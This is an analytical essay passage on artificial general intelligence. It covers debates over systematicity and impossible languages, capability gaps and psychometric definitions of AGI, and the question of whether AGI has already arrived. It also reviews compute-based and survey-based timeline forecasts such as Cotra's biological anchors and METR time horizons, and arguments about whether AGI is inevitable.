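*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (Woydt and Wüst, 2025) objects that such networks succeed only in a very narrow set-up. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) tested the 2023 network on 100 new strings from the language in the original experiment, changing which words stood for which colours. The network was always right on 51 strings, sometimes right on 24 and never right on 25. It could learn a word for repeating something any number of times from two to eight, the range in its training, but not a word for "repeat nine times" or even "repeat once".

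Goodale and Mascarenhas also argue that perfect scores would not have met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. They imagine a language with only four sentences. A mind could store the four as a list and use them all correctly, but the list would not explain why every speaker knows all four and nobody knows just three. Symbols with parts provide the explanation that Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted.

This answer is fair to the original argument, but it makes the argument much less useful for predicting where machines will fail. If a network can behave systematically by implementing a system of symbols, the theory does not rule out any task for networks. The cruder version, that networks trained in the ordinary way will mishandle new combinations, is a testable prediction, and it was correct in 2017.

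It is less clear how far that prediction holds for large models. GPT-4 got only 58% on the 2023 task, but it is now an old model. The network that Goodale and Mascarenhas tested had 1.4 million parameters, and GPT-3 had 125,000 times as many. Systems that write working programs must constantly combine familiar parts in new ways, though they may do it less reliably than people.

### Impossible languages

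The linguist Noam Chomsky holds that children learn to speak quickly because they are born with a "universal grammar", which limits what a human language can be like. One proposed limit is that grammatical rules depend on phrases and never on counting words. A language that put a verb's ending four words after the verb would then be impossible for people to acquire in the normal way. In a 2023 essay, Chomsky and two co-authors wrote that programs like ChatGPT are "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible" and learn both kinds of language with equal ease.

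Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, tested this with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They made several altered versions of a collection of English text and trained a fresh copy of GPT-2 on each. In some versions they shuffled the words of every sentence, either at random or in a fixed order that depended on the sentence's length. In others they reversed all or part of the sentence, or moved the verb's ending, as in "He clean his very messy bookshelf -s".

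They measured how well each copy had learned its language by its perplexity:

perplexity = 2^(average of −log₂ p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each word, or piece of a word, that actually came next. A perplexity of 20 means the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely options, so lower is better.

GPT-2 had the lowest perplexity on unaltered English throughout, and the highest on randomly shuffled English. But its perplexity on the reversed languages was close to that on English, and moving the verb endings made very little difference. In a closer test, the model predicted verb endings more confidently in their natural place, though it also learned the counting rules. Kallini and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 favours languages in which words that help to predict each other are close together, as they usually are in human languages.

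#### How Chomsky's defenders reply

Bowers and Mitchell (2025) say in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* that these results support Chomsky. Randomly shuffled text has no word order to learn, so a model's failure to learn it shows nothing about grammar. Shuffling by length creates a different random word order for each sentence length, which gives the model more to learn. When an impossible language followed one simple rule, GPT-2 learned it almost as easily as English.

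Tim Hunter made a different objection in 2025. He argued that the study never compared impossible languages with ones whose rules depend on phrases. In the natural version of the verb test, the ending comes straight after the verb, so a learner can master the rule without knowing what a phrase is.

Tests on more languages have also weakened the original result. Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, altered nine real languages in six ways each, and GPT-2 did better on the real language in 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what chance would give. *Anything Goes?* (2025) found that GPT-2 usually learned real languages better than altered ones, but the two groups overlapped in difficulty. Russian, Turkish and Arabic were harder for it than English with the words shuffled in groups of three.

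*Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with larger models. The table shows how much higher each model's perplexity was on the altered language than on its natural counterpart.

| Alteration to English | GPT-2 (about 0.1 billion parameters) | Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb ending moved four words | 32.9% | 13.2% | 1.2% |
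| Sentence partly reversed | 9.9% | 6.9% | 2.9% |
| Words shuffled by sentence length | 58.3% | 36.6% | 17.0% |
| Words shuffled at random | 83.9% | 91.8% | 39.3% |

The gap nearly disappears for the simple rules and stays large for random shuffling, as Bowers and Mitchell would expect. But the comparison is not quite fair, because the larger models had already learned ordinary English before Jia and colleagues trained them further on the altered text. They may have been mapping that text back to English.

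Chomsky's claim is therefore too strong as stated, but close to the truth for impossible languages with simple rules. People may also be more like the models than Chomsky assumes. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) cites a 2003 experiment in which people learned an impossible variant of Italian about as quickly and accurately as real Italian.

Even if Chomsky is completely right, his claim has limited implications for AGI. A machine that can learn languages people can't is a poor model of a child, but it has an extra ability. The claim matters for AGI only if the inborn limits that keep people from learning those languages also let children learn from so little data, and if machines cannot make up for lacking them.

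### The gaps people name today

#### Learning from little data

A child hears roughly 100 million words by about age 13. Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. That is roughly 11 trillion words, about 110,000 times as many as the child hears.

The comparison exaggerates the difference in some ways. Children also see and touch things, and they begin with brains shaped by evolution. Llama 3 learned language from its text, but also some chemistry, law and programming. The text that Kallini and colleagues altered came from BabyLM, a collection made to be about as large as a child's experience of language, and models trained on it do learn a fair amount of grammar. So Llama 3 used some of those trillions of words to learn about many subjects. The gap is still enormous, and it matters most where data is scarce, as with a rare disease or one customer's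 habits.

The AI researcher François Chollet proposed in 2019 that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, and designed the ARC tests to measure it. In the first version, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024. Later that year, the company's o3 model, which reasoned at length before answering, scored 76%.

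ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses small games with no instructions, so players must discover the rules and the goal. At its release, people could finish all the games, while the leading models scored below 1% on a measure that also penalises wasted moves. Training on large amounts of text does little to prepare a model for these games. But low scores at launch are weak evidence of a lasting limit, because scores on the first version of ARC-AGI also started low and later rose.

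#### Learning after training

The numbers set during a language model's training normally stay fixed after release. Anything the model learns while working lasts only as long as the relevant text is in its context, the material it can take into account at once. To work around this limit, developers have models write notes and read them later. This works well for facts but probably less well for skills, since people learn a skill like playing the violin through practice rather than by keeping notes.

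It is hard to keep training a model while it is in use, because training a network on new material tends to damage what it learned before. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this "catastrophic interference" in 1989, so cognitive science identified the obstacle decades before it mattered commercially.

#### World models

A world model is an internal representation of how a situation works, good enough to predict what would happen if something changed. Critics often say that language models have none and only reproduce patterns in text, but the evidence is mixed. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They found that it had developed an internal record of the board, and that altering this record changed the moves it predicted.

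Keyon Vafa and colleagues got a less encouraging result in 2024 with a network trained on New York taxi routes. It gave correct directions nearly every time, but the street map implied by its answers included streets that do not exist. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, its directions were correct only about two-thirds of the time. Networks can evidently model a simple world well but a messier one badly, and ordinary test scores may not show the difference.

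### Measures of AGI built on psychology

Identifying gaps one at a time doesn't show how many there are, so some researchers start from a theory of human abilities that aims to be complete. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory sorts abilities into broad groups based on which scores rise and fall together when many people take large sets of tests. For example, someone who does well on one vocabulary test usually does well on another, but may be poor at remembering sounds.

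Hendrycks and colleagues based their definition of AGI on this theory. They divided it into ten components worth 10 points each.

| Component | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
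| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The separate scores are more informative than the total. GPT-5 gets full marks in mathematics and none for storing memories, and adding the scores lets the first offset the second. Multiplying them instead, on the grounds that a mind needs every component, would give both models a total of zero.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the research behind the theory supports its account of people, but not the weights Hendrycks and colleagues chose for machines. The research also doesn't establish that a test measures the same thing in both. For example, repeating a list of digits backwards tests the memory of someone who has just heard them, but is closer to copying from a page for a model that still has them in its context.

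The Google DeepMind framework by Burnell and colleagues compares a system with a sample of adults on each faculty separately and presents the results as a profile, which avoids the problem of how to weight the faculties. This makes it harder to reduce a system's progress toward AGI to a single figure, such as 57%, which is probably an advantage.

### Whether AGI has already arrived

In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who work in philosophy, computer science and linguistics, argued in a *Nature* comment that AGI is already here. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes much of their argument, along with replies from philosophers.

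Chen and colleagues start from the common definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They argue that we should judge machines' intelligence as we judge other people's, by what they say and do. They think current models have already given better evidence of general intelligence than we ask of any individual person.

They also respond to common claims about what machines lack. They say that having a world model requires only the ability to answer questions about what would happen if things were different. They argue that intelligence does not require a body, since people would call an alien intelligent even if it spoke to us only by radio. Nor, in their view, does it require setting one's own goals, which models do not do, since the Oracle at Delphi also spoke only when asked. They add that needing more data to learn a skill does not make the skill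 weaker, just as a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays as well as one who took a single year.

Several of the replies make good points. Daniel Story notes that Chen and colleagues define AGI by what humans can do, but then call it bias to count movement, which humans can do. Will Conner objects that general intelligence may require forming new goals in new situations, and that the comparison with an oracle assumes it does not. Tim Maudlin raises an old counterexample, a look-up table large enough to hold a good answer to every possible question. It would pass any typed test without being intelligent, so Maudlin thinks we have to consider how a system produces its answers as well as how good they are.

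Like Searle's Chinese room, this objection hardly affects AGI defined by ability. The case for AGI is weakest in the chess example, which works for a skill that someone has already acquired. But when an office changes how it works, an employee who would take ten years to learn the new way is not as good as one who would take three weeks. Learning is itself a cognitive task, and when ARC-AGI-3 came out a month after the announcement, models were still far behind people at learning unfamiliar tasks. The announcement was therefore premature by the definition Chen and colleagues chose. The mathematical proofs that followed in 2026 strengthen their case on reasoning, but they are not evidence about learning on the job.

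### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, think that both sides of such disputes mistakenly assume that all minds fall on one scale, with AGI at the human level. Like Seth, they define intelligence by the goals a system can achieve in various environments. There are countless kinds of goal and environment, and no correct way to weight them, so there is no single scale.

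They call AI "strange" because it combines superhuman and subhuman performance in patterns we do not see in people. Their examples include image classifiers, which can give a photograph an absurd label after a change too slight for a person to notice. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that the classifiers were responding consistently to real features of the images that people cannot see, although critics had taken the errors as proof that classifiers understand nothing. Humans also make odd mistakes, and nobody treats our susceptibility to optical illusions as evidence that we lack general intelligence.

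On this view, neither a single bizarre failure nor a high IQ score shows how close a system is to general intelligence. That seems right, and it is a good reason not to use the human profile of abilities as a standard for intelligence in general.

The human profile is still the right standard for some practical questions. People designed jobs, schools and offices around human abilities, so a machine that lacks one of those abilities will often need a person's help. But the profile is a poor guide to how much machines will change the world, since systems that cannot form lasting memories have already settled famous open problems in mathematics. If machines keep developing unevenly, they will far exceed us in most respects by the time their weakest ability reaches the human level, so AGI, strictly defined, could arrive well after the changes people expect it to bring.

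### From gaps to dates

A long list of gaps is not by itself a strong reason to expect AGI late, though people often treat it as one. Its length depends partly on how finely its author divides the gaps, and researchers can work on many of them at once. In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) lists 23 constraints on general intelligence, argues that progress on one does not carry over to the others, and infers that AGI is further off than believers in scaling suppose. Bakshi started with thirty constraints and merged some of them.

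How closely the gaps are connected matters more than how many there are. Suppose AGI requires closing 23 gaps, and each has a 90% chance of closing by 2040. If they are independent, the chance that all of them close is

0.9²³ ≈ 0.09

or 9%. If they all depend on one discovery, such as a better way of learning from experience, the chance is 90%. Cognitive science offers some clues about this, because it studies which human abilities depend on one another. But abilities that go together in people may come apart in machines, so the clues are weak.

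Past cases are also a poor guide to how long a particular gap will last. Models went from near-total failure to near-total success on SCAN's "jump" problem in six years, and from 5% to 76% on the first ARC test in a few months. Catastrophic interference has troubled researchers since 1989. All three looked like basic defects when people first described them, and nothing in the descriptions indicated which would be solved quickly.

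A list of gaps is more useful for deciding what to watch. Someone who thinks learning on the job is the main obstacle can say in advance what would change their mind, such as a model that gets clearly better at its work over six months in an office without losing its other skills. They should expect AGI sooner if that happens, and later if several more years of heavy investment pass without it.

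## Estimating when AGI will arrive

To put a date on AGI, a forecaster needs something to measure and an idea of how fast it is changing. For decades, forecasters favoured computing power. They estimated how much the brain has, worked out when computers would match it, and expected AGI around then. This is the most direct use of brain science in AGI forecasting, and some of the predicted dates have passed without AGI arriving.

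### How much computing a brain does

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec started from the retina, the best-understood part of the nervous system. He estimated how many operations a computer would need to do the retina's job, then scaled up to the whole brain and got 10¹³ operations per second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed around 2010, and human-level AI to arrive with them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, notes in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not arrive with them. Kurzweil's 2001 estimate for the brain was 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, 2,000 times Moravec's.

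Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, made a more careful attempt after consulting more than 30 experts. Carlsmith's unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers stored in a standard computer format, and FLOP/s is the number of these per second. The report uses four methods:

- Count what the brain's parts do. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each passes on a signal between once every ten seconds and once a second, and modelling a signal might take 1 to 100 FLOP. Multiplying the low figures gives 10¹³ FLOP/s, and multiplying the high ones gives 10¹⁷.
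- Take a part of the brain whose job machines can already roughly do, such as the retina, and scale up, as Moravec did.
- Use the brain's energy supply to set a ceiling. Physics requires at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules to erase one bit of information at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If each FLOP involves erasing at least one bit, the brain cannot be doing more FLOP/s than that.
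- Use the rate at which signals travel around the brain as a clue to how much it computes. Carlsmith discusses this only briefly.

Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, and gave less than a 10% chance that matching it takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. The range is wide partly because some neuroscientists trust simple models of neurons until someone shows that they leave out something important, while others assume that the biological detail matters until someone shows otherwise.

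These figures describe how much computing power would be enough with the right software, which Carlsmith says "may be very hard to create". In 2020 a $10,000 chip could do 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku could do 4 × 10¹⁷. Machines about as fast as a brain therefore already existed, so no one could predict from speed alone when AGI would arrive.

### Biological anchors

Moravec's forecast left out training, which takes far more computing than running the finished system. One image classifier that Carlsmith mentions uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label a picture, but took 10¹⁹ to train.

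In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, built a forecast around training. It estimated when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. That is not quite AGI, though Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) suggests it would probably have to be about as smart as people.

Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020. Nobody knew, so Cotra used six "biological anchors", which are guesses based on the brain or its history:

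- The lifetime anchor is the computation a brain does while its owner grows up.
- The evolution anchor is the computation done by every nervous system since the first neurons.
- The genome anchor assumes a model with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes.
- Three neural network anchors assume a model that does about as much computing as a brain, and estimate the cost of training it from experience with existing networks. They differ in how long the system must wait to learn whether it did well. A slot machine gives its answer in a second, but the founder of a company might wait ten years.

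Cotra gave the three neural network anchors a combined 65% of the weight, the evolution and genome anchors 10% each, and the lifetime anchor 5%. She reserved the remaining 10% for the possibility that all six were too low.

Cotra then estimated when somebody could afford the computation. Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve about every 2.5 years, that better algorithms would halve the amount of computation needed every two to three years, and that companies would keep spending more, up to 1% of the largest economy's annual output. The result was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100.

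#### A lifetime, evolution and the largest training runs

The lifetime anchor starts from a short sum. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain that runs for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, does

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ s = 10²⁴ FLOP

For the evolution anchor, Astral Codex Ten gives the sum as 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons, times 10²⁰ animals alive at any moment, times 10⁵ FLOP/s per animal:

10¹⁶ × 10²⁰ × 10⁵ = 10⁴¹ FLOP

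The last figure treats every animal as a tiny worm, because worms are so numerous that the rest hardly affect the total.

The table compares the anchors with real training runs. All anchor figures except the unadjusted lifetime are Cotra's median estimates, as summarised by the research organisation Epoch AI in 2022.

| Training run or anchor | FLOP |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | about 10²³ |
| One human lifetime, unadjusted | 10²⁴ |
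| Google's PaLM (2022) | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| xAI's Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Lifetime anchor, after Cotra's adjustments | 10²⁸ |
| Neural network, short wait | 10³² |
| Genome | 10³³ |
| Neural network, medium wait | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| Neural network, long wait | 10³⁷ |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ |

PaLM passed the unadjusted lifetime figure in 2022, and Grok 4 used about 500 times that figure, but neither was an AGI. So either people learn with far less computation than current methods need, or counting only the computation of childhood leaves out much of what evolution contributed. Cotra expected this problem, so she gave the lifetime anchor only 5% of the weight and adjusted it upward.

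Grok 4's training run is the largest in Epoch AI's published findings, but companies often keep their training compute secret, so someone may well have done a larger one. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asks forecasters whether anyone will reach 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, training runs would reach the adjusted lifetime anchor about two years after Grok 4, in 2027.

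The evolution anchor is 200 trillion times the size of Grok 4's training run. It leaves out the compute needed to simulate the animals' environment. It also assumes that a second run of evolution would succeed, and we can't justify that assumption because of the selection effect discussed earlier. The anchor is therefore not a secure upper limit, although some people treat it as one because engineers who knew nothing about cognition could in theory rerun evolution.

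### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky thought it was a mistake to estimate when AGI will arrive by comparing the computation used by brains and AI systems. He pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody concludes that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because we know that brains and chips use energy in very different ways. He argued that brains and AI systems probably use computation in equally different ways, and that comparing their computation seems more reasonable only because we know less about how they use it.

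Yudkowsky held that when AGI arrives depends on three things: the available computing power, how much people know about cognition and algorithms, and how much computing power AGI needs at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot the first on a graph, but they have no good measure of the second and know almost nothing about the third. Because knowledge accumulates, he expected the computing power needed to keep falling, probably through new methods that nobody could name in advance. He therefore thought Cotra's estimated date was too late.

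Cotra's forecast included improvements in algorithms, but Yudkowsky doubted that a steady rate of improvement could represent them. He argued that if algorithms had become only about 50 times more efficient since 2006, someone with 2006 methods and 50 times the computing power should be able to match the AI of 2021, which he thought was plainly false.

Astral Codex Ten collects several replies. Carl Shulman, who co-wrote the paper on evolution discussed earlier, argued that computing power deserves most of the attention because it had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of researchers had grown by only a few. Researchers also tend to find new methods once they have enough computing power to try them. Mark Xu suggested that an algorithm benefits from extra computing power only up to a point, and that new algorithms mainly raise that point. This would explain why methods from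 2006 could not match AI from 2021 however much computing power they had.

Paul Christiano tested a similar idea on chess programs. A team could have won the 1995 computer chess championship on about a fiftieth of the winner's computing budget with modern software, or on less than a thousandth with modern hardware, which suggests that hardware contributed more to progress. But nobody could have reached the standard of 2015 by running the 1995 program on faster machines, which suggests that software contributed more. The experiment therefore gives a little support to both sides, depending on which year's performance you try to match.

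Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's chief executives, gave a more modest defence in his essay *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He argued that the anchors indicate roughly when AGI becomes plausible and when its absence would be surprising. That seems a fair use of them, but such bounds are much less informative than a median of 2052 appears to be.

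### What the forecast got right

Astral Codex Ten returned to the forecast in February 2026 with *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* The post credits Cotra with predicting that AI would improve mainly through more computation and that companies would spend enormous sums on data centres. It also argues that nothing since 2020 has been as disruptive as the new methods Yudkowsky expected.

The date now looks too late, and Cotra had moved it to about 2040 by 2022. The main mistake was underestimating the rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra relied mostly on one study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 network had halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress than the study found, and acknowledged that this part of the forecast had received the least research. Later work found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks at the frontier than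 on easy ones that researchers have mostly solved.

The forecast implied that effective computation, which is computation adjusted for better algorithms, would grow about 3.6-fold a year. According to Astral Codex Ten, it actually grew about 10.7-fold. A simple calculation shows how much this matters:

years needed = log(computation required / computation available) / log(growth per year)

GPT-3 used about 10²³ FLOP. If transformative AI needs 10³³, the gap is a factor of 10¹⁰. Growth of 3.6-fold a year would close it in 18 years, by 2038, and growth of 10.7-fold a year would close it in just under 10 years, by 2030. Cotra's median was later than 2038 because in her full forecast she expected growth to slow and gave some weight to larger anchors. When John Crox put the measured growth rates into a later version of the model, it also gave 2030.

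That doesn't show that the corrected model is right. Astral Codex Ten says that 2030 matches what people in the field now expect, but those people have seen the same data, so their agreement is weak evidence for the model.

The same formula implies that uncertainty about the brain's computing power has little effect on the forecast. If Carlsmith's estimate is ten times too low, and the estimate of the computation needed for training is too low by the same factor, the date moves about one year later at the measured growth rate. Carlsmith's whole range, from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, corresponds to a difference of about four years in the date. Even an exact figure for the brain would therefore change such a forecast much less than correcting the figure for algorithms did.

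The growth rate is also the part most likely to change. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, their share of the world's new chips will double every year, which can't go on for long.

### The record of past predictions

Forecasts based on the brain are a small part of a long and rather discouraging record of AGI predictions. *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, collects 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, going back to 1950. More than a third put it between 15 and 25 years after the prediction, which is soon enough to be exciting but too far off for anyone to check soon.

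Platt's law is a joke that every forecast puts AI thirty years away. Yudkowsky pointed out that the median in Cotra's 2020 report, which he gave as 2050, was exactly thirty years away. According to Astral Codex Ten, Matthew Barnett checked the law against a larger collection of predictions and found that the trend in the full data did not fit it well. The fit improved after he dropped predictions later than 2100, and the median prediction was then 25 years away. But choosing which predictions to drop after seeing the data is a poor way to confirm a law.

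If forecasters always put AGI a comfortable number of years away, the predicted date would move back by about a year every year. That is roughly what happened between the 1960s and the 2010s, but recent forecasts have moved earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of AI researchers in which the median date moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. Forecasters are now responding to something, though they may be overreacting. Past errors don't show whether current forecasts are too early or too late, since Moravec's date was too early and Cotra's was probably too late.

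### What the surveys ask

That survey, by Katja Grace and colleagues, is also the clearest example of how much a question's wording affects forecasts. In 2023, they asked researchers when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and the median answer was 2047. When they asked about every *occupation* instead, the median was 2116.

Sarma and colleagues explain the 69-year gap between the two dates by saying that automating all labour also requires businesses to adopt the technology. But in both questions, respondents were told to think about feasibility, not adoption. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The two dates should therefore be close together, and the gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view. Sarma and colleagues add that asking about the same milestone in different ways can shift the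 answer by 10 to 15 years.

In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel about a different milestone, AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives a median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, who have an unusually good record on other forecasting questions. Both dates assume that the milestone arrives this century. Someone who thinks there is an 80% chance of that, and accepts the experts' median on that assumption, would put the chance of reaching the milestone by 2050 at 40%.

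| Forecast | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution | 2052 |
| Grace and colleagues, asked in 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, asked in 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, 2026 | AI beats top professionals in non-physical work, if this happens by 2100 | 2050 |
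| Forecasting Research Institute superforecasters, 2026 | The same | 2047 |

Averaging the dates in this table or reading them as a trend would be a mistake because the milestones differ. For example, a machine that can do every occupation would have to be able to fix a sink, which the last milestone does not require.

For a panel report published in March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked how likely scaling up current approaches was to yield AGI, without specifying a date. Of 475 respondents, 76% thought it was unlikely or very unlikely. Someone could agree with them and still expect a new method to produce AGI by 2032, although people often quote the result as evidence that AGI is far off. It is also hard to say what counts as a current approach. Companies had only recently begun to train models to reason at length before answering, and a respondent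 could reasonably have classed that as either scaling or something new.

### Time horizons

A newer forecasting method extrapolates a trend in what machines can do, without relying on comparisons to the brain or on people's opinions. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI systems. A system's time horizon is how long people take on tasks that it completes half the time, so a system that succeeds on half of the tasks that take people two hours has a horizon of two hours.

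The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment and colleagues found in METR's November 2026 report that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. If that pace continues, models will reach two working weeks (80 hours) about six months after the report and a working year (2,000 hours) around the autumn of 2028. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners who assume AGI is far off should reconsider once AI can finish software projects of several weeks without help. On this trend, that could happen in 2027.

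Nobody knows what horizon an AGI would need. Few people work for a year on one task that they could not split into shorter ones, so a few months might be enough. A more serious problem is that succeeding half the time is a low standard for most jobs, and the 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers. Epoch AI tried six models, including the two that lead its capabilities index, on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee (*Our latest work*, November 2026). The trend is good evidence about when machines will do long software projects, but extending it to a date for AGI assumes that the other abilities will follow soon after.

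### Patel and Erdil

In November 2026, two well-informed people drew quite different conclusions from much the same evidence. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had thought earlier in the year that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was how fast AI had advanced in mathematics.

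Two weeks later, in a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation. He also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029.

The two views differ partly because they concern different milestones. Full automation presumably includes plumbing and surgery, while Patel was describing expertise. A person could hold both views if they expected AI to take ten years longer to master physical work than mathematics. But the two sides also seem to disagree about what the mathematical results show.

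Patel's earlier caution came largely from comparing language models with human learners. In the 2025 essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel argued that language models, unlike employees, do not get better at a job by doing it. The proofs of 2026 did not remove that weakness, but they made it more plausible that AI could soon do the research needed to remove it, which may be why they changed Patel's view so much.

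Erdil had less reason to be surprised. His *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2025) discusses Moravec's observation that abstract reasoning is easier for machines than perception and movement, which evolution had far longer to refine. Anyone who holds that view should expect AI to become good at mathematics early, and should not take this as a sign that everything else will soon follow. Even so, Erdil has changed his estimate slightly. In an April 2025 interview with Patel, he put AGI at around 2045.

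The proofs do not settle which of them is right, because both views can accommodate them.

The proofs and the corrected growth rates in Cotra's model did not come from findings about cognition. Ideas about cognition do affect how Patel and Erdil interpret the evidence, since Patel compares models with human learners and Erdil relies on Moravec's point about evolution. But both ideas predate the recent changes in their forecasts, so neither can explain the timing of those changes.

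## Whether AGI is inevitable

Cotra's forecast assumed that companies would keep spending more on training, and most forecasts of AGI assume something similar. People who call AGI inevitable think this assumption is safe. They may mean one of three things:

- AGI is *unstoppable*. It will arrive whatever people do, even if they all try to prevent it.
- AGI is the *default*. It will arrive unless enough people act together to prevent it.
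- AGI is *likely*. It will probably arrive, even allowing for the chance that people prevent it.

A forecaster can think AGI is likely without thinking it is unstoppable. She might, for example, give it a 70% chance of ever arriving and assign part of the other 30% to people choosing not to build it.

The claim that AGI is unstoppable is almost certainly false if taken literally. If every AI company switched off its data centres tomorrow and nobody switched them on again, nobody would build AGI. People who call it unstoppable usually seem to mean that AGI is the default outcome and that collective action to stop it will fail. This political prediction could be right.

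### What developers have said

Van Rooij and colleagues criticize some companies for claiming to be on the verge of creating AGI "whether we want to or not", which would make it unstoppable. They reply that AGI cannot be inevitable without a tractable procedure for building it, but their theorem does not show that no such procedure exists. In his emulation argument, Chalmers treats AGI only as the default outcome, since the "defeaters" that could stop it include active prevention.

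In 2023 Altman and two other founders of OpenAI, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the benefits of superintelligence are enormous, that the cost of building it falls every year, and that more and more groups are trying to build it. In their view "stopping it would require something like a global surveillance regime", and even that might fail. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that progress in AI is "inexorable, driven by forces too powerful to stop", though people can steer it.

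Altman and his colleagues describe something that might stop superintelligence, so they treat its arrival as the default rather than as inevitable. Amodei's wording is stronger, but the forces he has in mind are presumably money and rivalry, which depend on what people do. Both companies also benefit if investors and regulators believe that AI will advance regardless, which is a reason to examine their arguments rather than take their word for the conclusion.

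### Why a halt would be hard

If only one company stops working toward AGI, it may lose customers and staff to its rivals, and AGI may arrive at almost the same date anyway. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing, regardless of what the other does, although both would prefer that both stopped.

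Armies face the same pressure. In the public debate *Is Superintelligence Impossible?* (Dennett and Chalmers, 2019), Chalmers said that armies might at first use AI only to advise soldiers on targets. But in a serious war, he argued, waiting for human decisions would be too slow, so armies would let the machines fire.

Falling costs make a halt harder to maintain. Suppose the first AGI would cost $100 billion to train, and better chips and algorithms halve that cost every year. A ban would at first have to restrain only a handful of companies and governments. Ten years later the cost would be about $100 million, and the ban would have to restrain thousands of organisations.

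Some developers also publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, and nobody can withdraw them afterwards. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that 235 companies signed a letter defending this practice in July 2026. Many of these companies are not trying to build AGI but would probably resist restrictions on open models.

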